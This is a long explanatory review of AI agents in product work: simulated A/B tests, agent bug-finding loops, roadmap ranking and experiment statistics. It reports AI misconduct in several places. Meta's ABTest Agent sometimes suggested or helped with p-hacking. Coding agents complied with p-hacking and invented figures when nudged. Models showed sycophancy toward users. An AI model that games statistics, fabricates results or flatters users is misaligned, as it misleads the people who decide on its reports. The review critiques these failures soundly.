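A product team may not need a simulation to predict how individuals behave if it can predict which version of a page will win. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero (2026) simulated 67 past marketing A/B tests with known results. They used 1,000 agents per test and matched each agent to a real customer from the original test. The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly 70% of the time.

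For comparison, always guessing that the new version would win was right 57% of the time. The effects were so small that rerunning the same test on real customers would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulator therefore had little room to improve on the simple guess, and it leaned towards positive answers. When the researchers sorted the results into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulation agreed with the real test 41% of the time, against 33% for chance. They conclude that it is not yet useful for launch decisions without calibration.

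Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, report higher accuracy, 75% on tests of clicks and 80% on tests of subscriptions. They excluded tests with ambiguous outcomes, which is a fair way to measure skill but makes the task easier than a product team's. There were only 20 tests of each type, and the results depended heavily on the question format. The agents did well when they rated both versions together, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 45% when they saw one version at a time. The team chose the best format using the same 40 tests that it reports, so some of that format's advantage may be luck.

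A team also needs to know the size of an effect, not just its direction. In the sign-up case, the hard question was whether the new form lost the firm some paying customers, and the answer depended on a difference of less than half a percentage point. Hut and Masoero's agents greatly exaggerated effects. But in Persson's *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which used an archive of tests from the website Upworthy, raw model answers recovered only 39% of the human effect. A firm therefore can't scale down all simulated results by a standard factor.

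In both studies, human data could correct much of the error. Persson calibrated the model's answers against people's answers. Hut and Masoero based their correction on a comparison of simulated and actual behaviour from before each test, and it cut the squared error on 16 tests by a factor of about 77. But those data have to come from real customers, and a new product has few or none.

### Agents that use the product

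*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with 3,431 people in 12 studies that recorded where people would click first on a screen to complete a task. GPT-4.1 got the same screens and instructions. Its clicks had a significantly different distribution from people's in 53% of the tasks, even though a click seems easier to simulate than an opinion. Neither detailed personas nor the newer GPT-5.2 made a meaningful difference. All three authors work at UXtweak, two of them alongside university posts. The company sells user testing with real people, so it has an interest in this result, but the data come from its clients' ordinary studies.

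Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) let agents shop on Amazon's live website in *AGENT A/B*, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. The system gives each agent an invented biography and a task, such as finding a smart speaker under $40. Software reduces the page to a structured list of products, prices and filters. The agent chooses to search, open a product, apply a filter, buy or stop, and the software carries out that action in the browser. This repeats for up to 20 actions.

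The team compared Amazon's normal filter panel with a shorter one that hid less relevant options. It tested each with 500 agents, alongside a real A/B test with two million customers. With the normal panel, agents took about 6 actions per session, while people took about 16. People searched more than four times as often and looked at many more products. Agents were more likely to buy something, perhaps because they had a task and some of the people were only browsing.

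With the shorter panel, 414 agents bought something, compared with 403 with the normal one. Lu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, with a chi-squared value of 5.51, but the value calculated from their published counts is about 0.8. A gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. They also report that the agents' results pointed the same way as the human test, but they give no human figures for the shorter panel, so readers can't check this.

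The design also limits what the simulation can show, because the software strips out advertisements, banners and other clutter before the agent sees the page. That makes the agent faster and more reliable, but the simulation can't reproduce a customer who misses a button because a banner distracts her. Lu and colleagues present the system as a complement to tests with real users, not a replacement. Running it before testing with real users is cheap, at about $3 per session, and can at least reveal that a new panel doesn't work.

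### The Kitchen Loop

*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system for finding things that don't work in a product, tested on two products from the crypto company Almanak. The loop starts with a list of everything the product is supposed to do. An agent picks a realistic task from the list, attempts it as a user would and files a bug report for each failure, with steps to reproduce it. Coding agents then write fixes, other models review them, and the system merges the accepted changes and reruns a set of checks on the whole product.

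Some of the bugs were serious and easy to confirm. On two blockchains, a missing currency symbol stopped every trading strategy from running. In another case, an agent built a service for testing strategies on past data. All 38 of its automated tests passed, but nobody had started the service and sent it a job, and when someone did, every job failed.

Roy's remedy was to have the coding agent write user instructions and a different model follow them without seeing the code. He deliberately uses a weak model, because a strong one might fill in whatever the instructions left out and hide a problem that would stop a customer.

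In seven weeks the loop produced more than 1,094 merged code changes. This shows that it can keep finding work and getting it through its own review, but not how much better the products became for customers. A merged change can be a major repair, an extra test or a fix to the loop's own tools, and splitting a change in two would count it twice. Roy lists features shipped, bugs found and tests added as business outcomes, but not customers gained or kept.

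Roy also reports zero regressions, meaning that the loop's own checks never found a merged change that broke something that used to work. The checks evidently didn't catch everything, because he mentions elsewhere that models sometimes undid earlier work while resolving conflicts between changes, and that a person had to notice and restore it.

Almanak's products suit this method unusually well. One of them is a toolkit for programmers, so an agent that writes and runs code does much of what a customer does. Roy advises against using the loop where success depends on taste or where nobody can observe the right answer, and he excludes user research from its scope.

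Even so, about a fifth of the tasks deliberately go beyond what the product can do, and the agent reports which features it would have needed. The agent invented these tasks, however, and customers may never attempt them. Roy's system for debating such decisions had a related weakness. None of its 23 discussions between models about designs, code and strategy ended with a recommendation not to build. He has since added a step that requires an argument against building.

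### Broken steps and unmet needs

Suppose an agent testing the sign-up form reports that the card field rejects numbers typed with spaces. An engineer can check this by typing one in. The fault is in the product and anyone can reproduce it, so it doesn't matter that the agent is a poor imitation of a customer. The engineer can then use the logs to find out how many customers ran into the same fault.

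If a simulated user reports that small firms want to pay by PayPal, the team can't check the claim by looking at the product. Running 1,000 more simulated users would add little, since they all use the same model and may share its mistakes. Only customers can confirm the claim, by raising the need themselves in an interview or by using the option once it exists.

Simulated users are partly useful for finding confusing pages. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that models were better at navigating mobile apps than at behaving like people in them. But when asked specifically about possible failure points, the models helped predict where people would see problems. A product manager could use these predictions to decide which screens to test with real users.

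She could use simulated forecasts in the same way, to choose which of ten ideas to test first. Dropping the other nine on that basis is riskier. Hut and Masoero warn that screening by simulation may filter out changes that help customers the model represents badly, such as infrequent users. Those changes would never reach a live test, so the firm would have no data showing that the model was wrong.

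## How agents turn findings into roadmap proposals

By this point, the invoicing firm has interview transcripts, a list of broken steps, support tickets and logs of what people click. Its three proposals, for the card field, the large customer's export feature and the old database, still compete for the same engineers. An agent can read all the material in minutes, but ranking the proposals is harder because it depends on guesses about what each would achieve.

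### From feedback to a ranked list

Several founders offer tools for this step, though the descriptions here come from sales pitches, not test results. The *Mimir* page on Product Hunt, a site where founders announce new products, describes a tool that takes pasted feedback, tickets or transcripts and returns ranked recommendations in 60 seconds, with each finding linked to quotations. A similar tool, mia, also takes in sales-call notes, app-store reviews and customers' reasons for leaving, according to a Product Hunt thread by sevil_kubilay, one of its makers.

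An agent must first split tickets and transcripts into separate remarks and match each remark to a customer. Otherwise it gives too much weight to customers who file many tickets. Suppose one large customer has filed 40 tickets about exports, and 30 small firms have each filed one about the card field. Exports lead by 40 to 30 if the agent counts tickets, but the card field leads by 30 to 1 if it counts customers.

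The agent then groups the remarks by problem, not by the solution people asked for. "Let me pay by PayPal" and "I only wanted to see the price" could both come from people who were not ready to commit. Usage data show how many others reach the same point without complaining. The agent needs both steps before it can draft possible changes, estimate what each would gain and cost, and rank them.

A practitioner quoted in *Semi-Automatic Quantification of Bayesian Networks for Software Decision Support* (2026) describes a more modest version already in use at a software research and development organisation. Language models draft an initial set of features from a project description and suggest an order that accounts for dependencies between them. The team reviews the draft, then the client validates it.

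### What a proposal should contain

If the list contains only titles and scores, the product manager has nothing to check. Each proposal should state the problem, the evidence, the expected effect, the cost and a test that could prove it wrong. For the card field, the agent could write either of these:

| Part | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The form has too many fields | Of 1,000 people who open the form each week, 400 leave, most of them at the card field |
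| Evidence | Users find the form frustrating | Logs of where people leave; eight of twelve people interviewed blamed the card field, two were comparing prices, two could not remember |
| Expected effect | Better conversion | Completion rises from 60% to at least 65%, and the share who end up paying stays near 15% |
| Cost | Low | Seven days of engineering and four weeks of test traffic |
| Test | Monitor after launch | An A/B test on 4,000 people; if completion rises by less than three points, the old form stays |

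The problem row leaves out the solution so that someone can suggest one that is easier to build, such as showing the price beside the card field. The evidence row includes the four people who did not blame the card.

The test row matters most. "Monitor after launch" can't fail as a test, because some metric will always have improved. Writing down a threshold in advance makes failure possible and lets the firm compare the agent's predictions with what happened. After twenty or thirty proposals, the firm would know whether to trust predictions like the agent's "at least 65%".

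### RICE scores

A common way to put proposals in order is a formula called RICE, which Sean McBride developed while working as a product manager at the software company Intercom. It combines four estimates:

RICE score = (reach × impact × confidence) ÷ effort

In Intercom's *RICE* (2018), reach is the number of people a project will affect in a set period, such as a quarter. Impact is how much it will affect each person, rated 3 (massive), 2 (high), 1 (medium), 0.5 (low) or 0.25 (minimal). Confidence is 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on how well supported the other estimates are. Effort is the team's total work in person-months. The score is a rough measure of benefit per month of work.

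| | Reach | Impact | Confidence | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1,600 |
| Feature B | 1,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Feature B with more confidence | 1,000 | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1,800 |

Feature A ranks above feature B until confidence in B passes 53%. Nobody can tell 50% confidence from 53% in a feature that doesn't exist, so a guess decides the order. On Intercom's own scale, the next step above 50% is 80%, which would give B a score of 2,400. Effort is also uncertain. If "two person-months" could mean 1.5 to 2.5, A's score could be anywhere from 1,280 to about 2,130.

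An agent can improve some of these numbers by counting reach from the logs and basing effort on how long similar work took. Impact and confidence are still guesses, though they may look more solid when they come from a system that has read 3,000 tickets. It is more useful to have the agent vary every guess within a plausible range and report which projects still rank highest; in this case, it would report a tie.

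The team could then spend a few days learning more about feature B. According to Tempo's guide *RICE score*, which draws on a talk by McBride, low confidence is a reason to research an idea further before committing to it, but not enough reason to reject it.

Tempo also explains that McBride's team compared projects against a single goal, the conversion rate, and that RICE works best when ideas share a measure like that. The invoicing firm's three proposals don't share one. The export feature reaches one customer, so even with massive impact, full confidence and one month of work, it would score 3. It would come last even if that customer provided a fifth of the firm's revenue. Intercom warns against using the scores as a fixed rule, because one project may have to come before another, or certain customers may not buy without a particular feature.

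*A better way to prioritize feature backlogs* describes how a team at the software company Grafana replaced RICE with its own method, whose scores for customer impact, excitement, relative size and business impact are also estimates.

### Can models pick the winner?

Every impact score is a forecast, so an agent's ranking can only be as good as its forecasts. Amazon's simulated customers predicted A/B test results little better than a simple guess would. Another approach is to ask a model directly which version won.

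Squoosh, a company that sells predictions of this kind, tried this on 330 real tests, with discouraging results. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, showed screenshots of both versions to the model Gemini 3 Flash. The new version had won about 76% of the tests, so always choosing it would have been right that often. Dooskin therefore used a score that corrects for lucky guessing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. The model scored 0.14 overall and 0.11 on the tests with statistically significant results, where the margin of error included zero. A more expensive model did no better.

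Fifteen human experts scored about zero, although they agreed with each other fairly often. Dooskin suspects that experts and models have learned the same folk wisdom about what makes a good web page. In one test, the model voted all 36 times for an interactive introduction to the product, but the plain sign-up form won.

The model was more accurate when its votes mostly agreed, but a follow-up on new tests was too small to confirm this. Rerunning the model doesn't show whether its answers are right either, because its unanimous choices were the same in all 31 cases that two separate runs had in common, whether or not they were right. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in another setting, where the predictions for 18% of the conclusions were almost always wrong.

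A few months later Squoosh reported a much better result with UX-1, a model it had trained on records of people browsing websites. In *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026), UX-1 sorted 318 past tests into wins for the new version, wins for the old version and inconclusive results. It got 84% right, while three general-purpose models got between 51% and 62%. Always choosing the new version would have got 43%. UX-1 picked the new version in 126 tests and was right in 118 of them, but it missed another 19 tests that the new version had won.

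If this holds up, a firm could run 40% of its candidate tests and still find 86% of the winners. But the company was testing its own product on private data, and it doesn't know how much the websites overlap with those in the training data. The general-purpose models were small or inexpensive.

New versions also win less often at many firms. Dooskin cites an estimate that only 10% to 20% of expert-designed changes succeed, even at companies experienced in testing. If 15% of changes succeeded and UX-1's error rates stayed the same, about three-quarters of its picks would win, instead of 94%. Pasula and colleagues suggest that a team record the forecasts before its tests begin and also test some ideas that the model rejected, which would show how many winners the team was missing.

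Models have done much better at choosing between whole products. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested models on 30 technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. The projects started after the models' training ended, so the models could not have learned the results. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more. The researchers gave the same information to 346 managers and, in a separate exercise, to three investors with MBAs.

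The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of the pairs in the right order, compared with about 60% for the best human. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while the correlations for people ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model alone.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and the top score among many models will be slightly inflated by chance. Still, several models scored above 0.60 at forecasting how much real money projects raised. The amounts differed enormously, which probably made ranking the projects easier than choosing between two versions of a form. Models seem able to tell a strong idea from a weak one when both come with a full written description, but they seem to struggle when the options are close. Many roadmap decisions are close, because the team has already dropped its worst ideas.

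None of these studies gave a model a firm's actual backlog and checked the results a year later. Ratings of the proposals, such as the offline scores in *A/B Agent* (2026), are a poor substitute for measured outcomes.

### Fashionable and agreeable advice

A model can also lean towards certain answers regardless of the evidence. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, 2026), seven models had to choose between pairs of business strategies. Most favoured competing on a distinctive product over competing on low cost, long-term goals over short-term ones, and using AI to help workers over using it to replace them. The researchers call this "trendslop" and attribute it to training data full of popular business writing, though they did not test that explanation.

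They then ran more than 15,000 trials that varied the instructions to ChatGPT. On two of the seven choices, rewording never changed the share of fashionable answers by as much as 2%. In another 15,000 trials, descriptions of the company and its industry shifted the answers by 11% on average. When ChatGPT did not have to choose, it often recommended both strategies, which does not help a firm with only one team of engineers.

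Most firms may do better with a distinctive product, so a consistent preference for one isn't necessarily a mistake, and the study has no business results to compare the advice with. The small effect of context is more worrying, because an agent advising a firm that sells cheap invoicing software to joiners should sometimes recommend making it cheaper.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when asked what to study or invest in. When drafting a roadmap, an agent with this bias could rank an AI assistant above an export feature that a customer is waiting for.

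Reversing the order of the options also cut the fashionable answers by 19% in the trendslop study. This sensitivity to order may be fading, since *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found almost none in the 2026 language models it tested as judges. But in Squoosh's tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer only 53% of the time when the two pages were swapped. A team can check its own agent by asking every question with the options in both orders.

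Agents also tend to agree with whoever is asking. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied conversations about 30 decisions, and the model was more likely to agree than disagree with the user on all 30. In its replies to typical opening messages, the model gave more arguments for the user's view on 24 decisions and more against it on only 2.

Newer models are less likely to accept false claims. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites a comparison of 22 models in which advanced models accepted a false claim from an apparent authority on at most 11% of questions, while an older model did so on 80%. But roadmap questions rarely have a known correct answer. The same paper mentions an experiment in which models advising an executive recommended cutting investment more often when the executive's bonus depended on current earnings.

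This matters at the invoicing firm because the sales director and the head of engineering can each ask the agent what to build next. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) points out that managers often use ambiguity to advance their own department's interests. A model that tends to agree with its user would help them do this, and each could come to the meeting with a well-argued report in their own favour.

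As a precaution, the team can hide from the agent who wants which project. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), a study of finance tasks, arguing with a model's correct answer reduced its accuracy only slightly or moderately, but certain information about the user reduced it much more. Filtering the input with another model restored performance. The team can also have the agent argue against each proposal, including its top choice.

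### What the data leave out

Support tickets come from people who already use the product. They leave out customers who switched to a competitor over price without filing one, and people who have never heard of the firm don't appear in its logs either. An agent that ranks problems by the amount of feedback will therefore favour current customers, especially the largest and most talkative. Notes from lost sales help a little, but they only cover people who spoke to a salesperson.

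Promises are often missing too. Suppose the sales director told the large customer by phone that the export feature would be ready by March, but never wrote this down. The agent would give the feature a reach of one and rank it last. This is mostly a record-keeping problem, because once the promise is in the system, an agent can treat the date as fixed and plan around it, or point out that meeting it will delay the form.

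Telling an agent what the firm wants to be is harder. In *Product Management is Still All About Telling Stories* (2026), Josh Elman recalls running the team behind RealPlayer, an early program for playing audio and video online. Colleagues on the business side suggested showing an advertisement every time the program started, and had spreadsheets of the expected revenue. He was sure this was wrong but had no figures to support his view.

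An agent with access only to the firm's data would be in the same position, or might produce the spreadsheet itself. Advertising income is easy to estimate, but the damage to people's opinion of the program is slow and hard to measure. An agent can follow a rule such as "no advertisements at start-up" if the firm writes it into its strategy file. But someone must first decide whether the firm should give up the income, and that decision can't be made from tickets alone, however many there are.

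### The dispute over who finds what to build

Founders and investors expect agents to take on much of this work. Y Combinator has asked founders to build a system for it, and Mimir's makers promise one that "helps you figure out what to build and then builds it". Their case is reasonable, since no product manager can read every ticket and the Kickstarter forecasts suggest that human judgment isn't hard to beat.

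Marty Cagan, founder of the training and consulting firm Silicon Valley Product Group, thinks the future need for product managers depends on which kind people mean. In *AI and the Future of the Product Role*, Cagan (2026) expects less need for those who coordinate the delivery of features someone else chose. He says firms are already phasing out "product owners", who manage the list of tasks for engineers.

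Cagan thinks the important work is now product discovery, which means finding out what is worth building. Product leaders give a team a problem and a result to aim for. The team then tests prototypes to learn whether customers want the product and can use it, whether it works for the business, and whether engineers can build it. He says this depends on people with the right skills, which his firm sells courses in.

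Elman argues that making things now takes far less work but that judgment is as hard as ever. Teams used to complete the product loop only six or eight times a year, so they wrote specifications and argued before using any engineering time. Now they can build a rough version first, try it and then design it properly. In his view, the product manager's main task is to explain who will use the product and why it will matter to them, in a story clear enough for others to repeat. His essay appeared in the newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z, so investors don't all expect the same thing.

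People's record at choosing features is poor, which weakens the case for leaving the choice to them. Enterpret's *Key Lessons with Marty Cagan on Building in the AI Era* (2026) reports Cagan's figure that only about 20% of what teams ship achieves its aim when they work from a fixed list of features. This figure is rough and was published by a company that sells feedback software, but it is close to the success rate for A/B tests that Dooskin cites. If people and models are both often wrong, cheap prototypes and tests, which agents can also help build, are more useful than a better ranking. The disagreement is then mainly about who picks the problem and decides what counts as success.

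There is little research on how agents turn findings into roadmap proposals. *AI-Native Product Management* (Britto, 2026) cites a systematic review that describes work on language models in product management as early and mostly about single tasks.

In a Product-Led Alliance survey of 244 product professionals, 93.9% of teams used AI, but only 11.5% of respondents said it had made them more confident about what to build, and 12% reported clearer roadmaps (Salivio, 2026, *AI use widespread in product teams, but confidence lags*). The survey's sponsor, Mixpanel, sells software for analysing how customers use a product, so it has a commercial interest in one of the report's conclusions, that teams do better when they connect AI to trusted data.

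Few of these teams had asked AI for advice about roadmaps, so the low confidence figure doesn't show that its advice is bad. While 47.1% used AI to summarise customer feedback, only 14.3%, or about 35 people, used it to decide which customer problems came first. That is too few to show whether their choices improved.

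## How agents run experiments, and how the statistics go wrong

An A/B test shows a team whether its forecast was right. An agent could have done most of the work for the invoicing firm's test of the new sign-up form, such as writing the plan, building the second version and explaining the result. But the result is believable only if a few steps follow rules that neither the agent nor the product manager can change once the test has started.

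### Who does what in an A/B test

A team has to write its plan before the test starts, because each choice it makes after seeing results gives chance another opportunity to pass for success. For the sign-up form, the firm could divide the work like this:

| Step | In the sign-up test | What an agent can do | What to leave to fixed code or a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Asking for the card later gets more people through the form | Draft it from interviews and logs | A person decides that it is worth the visitors |
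| Primary metric | Share of people who finish the form | Suggest candidates and check that the logs record them | A person chooses one and the system locks it |
| Guardrails | Share of people who end up paying | List what the change could damage | A person sets the largest acceptable loss |
| Sample size | 2,000 people per version | Look up the usual rate and explain the trade-offs | Code does the calculation |
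| Random assignment | Half the people see each version | Fill in the settings | Code assigns people and checks the split |
| Fixed duration | Four weeks, plus 14 days for the last trials | Watch for crashes and missing data | Code ends the test on the planned date |
| Analysis | 60% against 68% | Pick from approved procedures and explain the output | Code computes every number |
| Decision | Keep the new form | Compare the result with the plan and recommend | A person decides, unless the firm has delegated the choice |

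To assign users at random, code typically turns each user's ID into a number that determines the version, so the same person sees the same form on every visit. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If an agent instead switched the new form on for mobile users first, a difference in results could come from the users rather than the form. The code should also compare the group sizes. A split of 2,000 to 1,800 would occur by chance less than once in 800 tests, so a fault is more likely, such as a page that crashes before the log records the visit.

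*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains that without random assignment a team can't say that the change caused the difference. It adds that unplanned looks at the data produce more false alarms than the stated rate, and that selective reporting makes both error rates and confidence intervals wrong.

Code should compute the numbers because a language model can generate a plausible figure where none exists. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes two coding agents that correctly recognised when they could not complete an analysis. But when the instructions nudged them towards the published result, they filled the gaps with output made up from figures in the published paper.

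Even with these safeguards, a valid test can produce a result that favors a harmful change if the team chose the wrong metric at the start.

### Users are the scarce input

Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, writing from the experimentation team at the music-streaming company Spotify, gives the standard formula for the number of users each version needs:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ δ²

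Here σ² measures how much the metric varies between users, and δ is the smallest effect that the team wants to detect. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the team accepts, and z₂ on the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. With the usual choices of 5% false alarms and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The square of their sum is about 7.8, and twice that is roughly 16. For a yes-or-no metric with a usual rate of p, σ² is p(1 − p), which gives a rule of thumb:

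n ≈ 16p(1 − p) ÷ δ²

If 5% of a shop's visitors buy something and the team hopes for a 5% relative improvement, to 5.25%, then δ is 0.0025. Each version needs 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0025² = 121,600 users. At 10,000 visitors a day, the two versions together take about 24 days. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many users and more than three months.

The same rule explains why the sign-up test left the product manager unsure. Detecting a five-point rise in completion from 60% takes about 1,540 people per version, and she had 2,000. But detecting a one-point fall from 15% in the paying share, her guardrail, takes 20,400 per version, or about 41 weeks of the firm's visitors. With 2,000 per version, the test could reliably detect only a fall of about 3.2 points or more, which would mean losing more than a fifth of the firm's new customers.

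An agent could write fifty versions of the shop's checkout page overnight, but testing them one after another against the old page would take more than three years. Teams can test unrelated parts of a product at the same time on the same visitors, but fifty versions of one page have to divide the visitors among them. Simulated users don't remove this limit because, as Persson points out, an A/B test on model responses is correct "only by assumption", whereas a test on people is correct by design.

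Agents can help reduce the number of users an experiment needs. A customer who ordered every week last year will probably order next week whichever page she sees. Such differences between customers make the page's effect harder to measure, but the analysis can remove some of this noise by subtracting what each customer's history predicts. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents searched company-style databases for useful predictors. Depending on the model, confidence intervals became 13% to 17% narrower on average than with no adjustment. Because interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, an experiment could reach the same precision with about 24% to 31% fewer users.

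Most of that saving doesn't require an agent. CUPED, a standard method that adjusts for how users behaved before the test, narrowed intervals by about 13% on the eight of ten tasks where the team could apply it.

### Why cheap ideas produce more false wins

A false win is a useless change that shows up as a significant improvement in a test. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless change produces a significant result 5% of the time, but half of those results look like losses, so each useless idea has a 2.5% chance of a false win. If the test has 80% power, each idea that works has an 80% chance of a real win.

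If a share w of all ideas work, then real wins make up 0.8w of all tests and false wins make up 0.025(1 − w). The share of wins that are false is:

0.025(1 − w) ÷ [0.025(1 − w) + 0.8w]

For 1,000 ideas, this gives:

| Ideas that work | Real wins | False wins | Share of wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 266.7 | 16.7 | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 80 | 22.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 16 | 24.5 | 60% |

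The test is equally strict in every row, and only the ideas get worse. When a change takes a week of engineering, people argue about it first and drop some of the weak ideas. If an agent can build it in an hour, teams are tempted to test everything, so the average idea tested will probably be worse. The share of false wins would stay the same if the agent's ideas were as good as the team's.

A firm might still gain from testing more. If it goes from testing 100 ideas, of which one in ten works, to testing 1,000, of which one in fifty works, its real wins double from 8 to 16, but its false wins rise from about 2 to about 25. Schultzberg argues that each false win makes a team put engineering work into shipping a feature that does nothing. False wins also cause harm if an agent uses past tests to propose new changes, because it will treat them as evidence of what customers like.

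Real tests seem to produce many false wins even without agents. Schultzberg cites an analysis by Berman and Van den Bulte of nearly 5,000 effects from Optimizely, a testing platform. They estimated that about 70% of the effects were zero and that 18% to 25% of significant results were false. With that share of zero effects and 80% power, only about 13% of significant results would be false, counting errors in both directions, so many of the tests were probably too small. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) found in simulations that up to half of discoveries could be false when 80% of effects were zero.

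A firm with many more ideas to test is likely to run smaller tests. Suppose it runs four times as many tests on the same visitors, each with a quarter of the users. If one idea in ten works, power falls from 80% to about 29%, and the share of wins that are false doubles to 44%. The firm finds 44% more real winners but four times as many false ones. It will also overestimate the winners' benefit, because an effect in a small test usually has to look large to be significant.

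### Repeated looks and many metrics

All these figures hold only if the team checks one metric once. If it tests a change that has no effect, checks the result at 20 evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it looks significant, the chance of a false alarm is about 25% instead of 5%. The measured gap between two identical versions drifts up and down by chance, and the team stops the first time the gap is large enough. An agent that sends a report every morning makes these repeated checks routine.

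Checking early is still useful, since a broken page shouldn't stay up for four weeks, but the test has to be designed to allow for it. Spotify mostly uses group sequential tests, which spread the 5% false-positive risk over several planned checks, so an early result has to be much stronger to count. Other tests stay valid however often anyone checks, but they are less likely to detect a real effect when results arrive in batches, which is why Spotify prefers planned checks.

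Extra metrics have a similar effect. With eight independent metrics, each tested at the 5% level, a useless change has about a 34% chance of appearing to move at least one. Schultzberg defends the simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of metrics that could justify a launch. A test with two such metrics and ten guardrails should use 2.5% for each of the two, not 0.4% for all twelve. A guardrail can only block a launch, so adding more doesn't create false wins, although each one might block a good change by mistake.

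This argument depends on each metric keeping its role. If the primary metric fails and an agent recommends launching because a guardrail happened to improve, the guardrail has become a second way for the experiment to succeed. The correction then has to account for all twelve metrics, and the mild one is no longer enough.

Bonferroni's correction covers only one experiment. For a firm's whole stream of experiments, *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (2017) proposes controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are wrong. It argues that avoiding even a single error is far too strict a goal when the number of tests is large and unknown. Schultzberg objects that false-discovery methods tolerate more errors where most ideas do nothing, and that each launch is a separate decision with its own cost. His objection is strongest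 for the metrics inside one test. A firm whose agents launch hundreds of tests also needs to know how many of its wins are false, which a correction within each test doesn't show.

Repeating the winning tests on new users is the easiest check to understand, and it requires few extra tests. In the one-in-fifty case, the firm would repeat about 40 of its 1,000 tests. On average, roughly 13 of the 16 real winners and fewer than one of the false winners would win again, reducing the share of false winners from 60% to under 5%. Repeating a test doesn't catch a logging fault that affects both runs. The check also fails if an agent can keep repeating a test until it wins.

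### Meta's ABTest Agent

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ABTest Agent, in which a model makes choices and code does the calculations. The agent retrieves, checks and explains the results of experiments, but leaves launch decisions to people. Unlike systems at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, it doesn't create the changes being tested.

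Staff can chat with the agent or schedule a request, such as a report every morning on how an experiment is doing and whether anything looks unusual. The model loads a "skill", a set of instructions for combining several tools. Following the skill for the morning report, the model looks up which dates have data and then requests results for exactly those dates. The tools reject any date outside the experiment. A compulsory check retrieves the platform's own assessments of the experiment's health.

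The model then fills in a template. The software won't issue the report if a section is empty, or if a table or figure doesn't trace back to the output of an approved tool. The model chooses every step, and code produces every number in the tables and figures.

At first the agent wrote its own Python code to reach Meta's systems, which was slow and often failed. It now mostly uses commands with fixed options, which rule out some analyses but make the common ones reliable. The team also restricted the agent's reference material to documents that experimentation experts had checked, because Meta's wider documentation was partly outdated and contradictory. The agent gave better answers with this smaller set.

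Of the agent's 97 skills, 52 help establish or restore trust in a result, for example by checking statistical validity or finding out why a metric moved. Only 12 cover results and analysis, but fetching results makes up 45% of use. Another 20% is diagnostics and health checks, and 15% is questions about what metrics mean. The team had hoped the agent would automate decisions and even come up with new changes, but most people wanted to know their numbers.

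Daley and colleagues also describe a more open-ended task that no skill covered. When asked about a strange metric, the agent queried the source tables and found in ten minutes that the system counted the metric twice on days when experiment versions rotated. Daley and colleagues estimate that a person would have needed a day. They also report that correctness "dropped meaningfully" when the agent drafted answers for an internal question forum, where it had no template to fill in and no tool output to cite, but they give no figure.

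The design also did not prevent p-hacking, the practice of searching through metrics, dates or user groups until one of them looks statistically significant. In some sessions the agent recommended it, for instance by suggesting that an experimenter remove readings from unfavourable days. Some experimenters asked for this kind of help, and the agent occasionally complied. One wanted to know whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Another had noticed that the result would become significant without a certain date, and asked the agent to find a valid reason to remove it.

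Every number in the resulting report could be correct. A 24-day test contains 18 seven-day periods, and the code will analyse any of them accurately. The error is in reporting one good period without mentioning the other 17. An analyst doing each comparison by hand would eventually run out of time, but the agent takes only seconds for each one.

Meta now audits completed sessions. The audit checks whether anyone searched across metrics or time windows, or excluded data or extended a running experiment after seeing results. People may look anywhere when debugging, but launch decisions must rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues don't report how often p-hacking occurred or how many cases the audit caught. Because the audit happens after a session ends, a team may already have acted on a bad result.

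### How the wording of a request changes the answer

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) studied the same behaviour directly in 640 sessions with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ordinary requests, and requests that only hinted at a preferred direction, shifted the estimates modestly. The agents could refuse to p-hack, but they complied when the researchers presented the same kind of search as legitimate analysis. The request at Meta for a "valid" reason to drop a date is similar, and the person who wrote it may not have thought of it as cheating.

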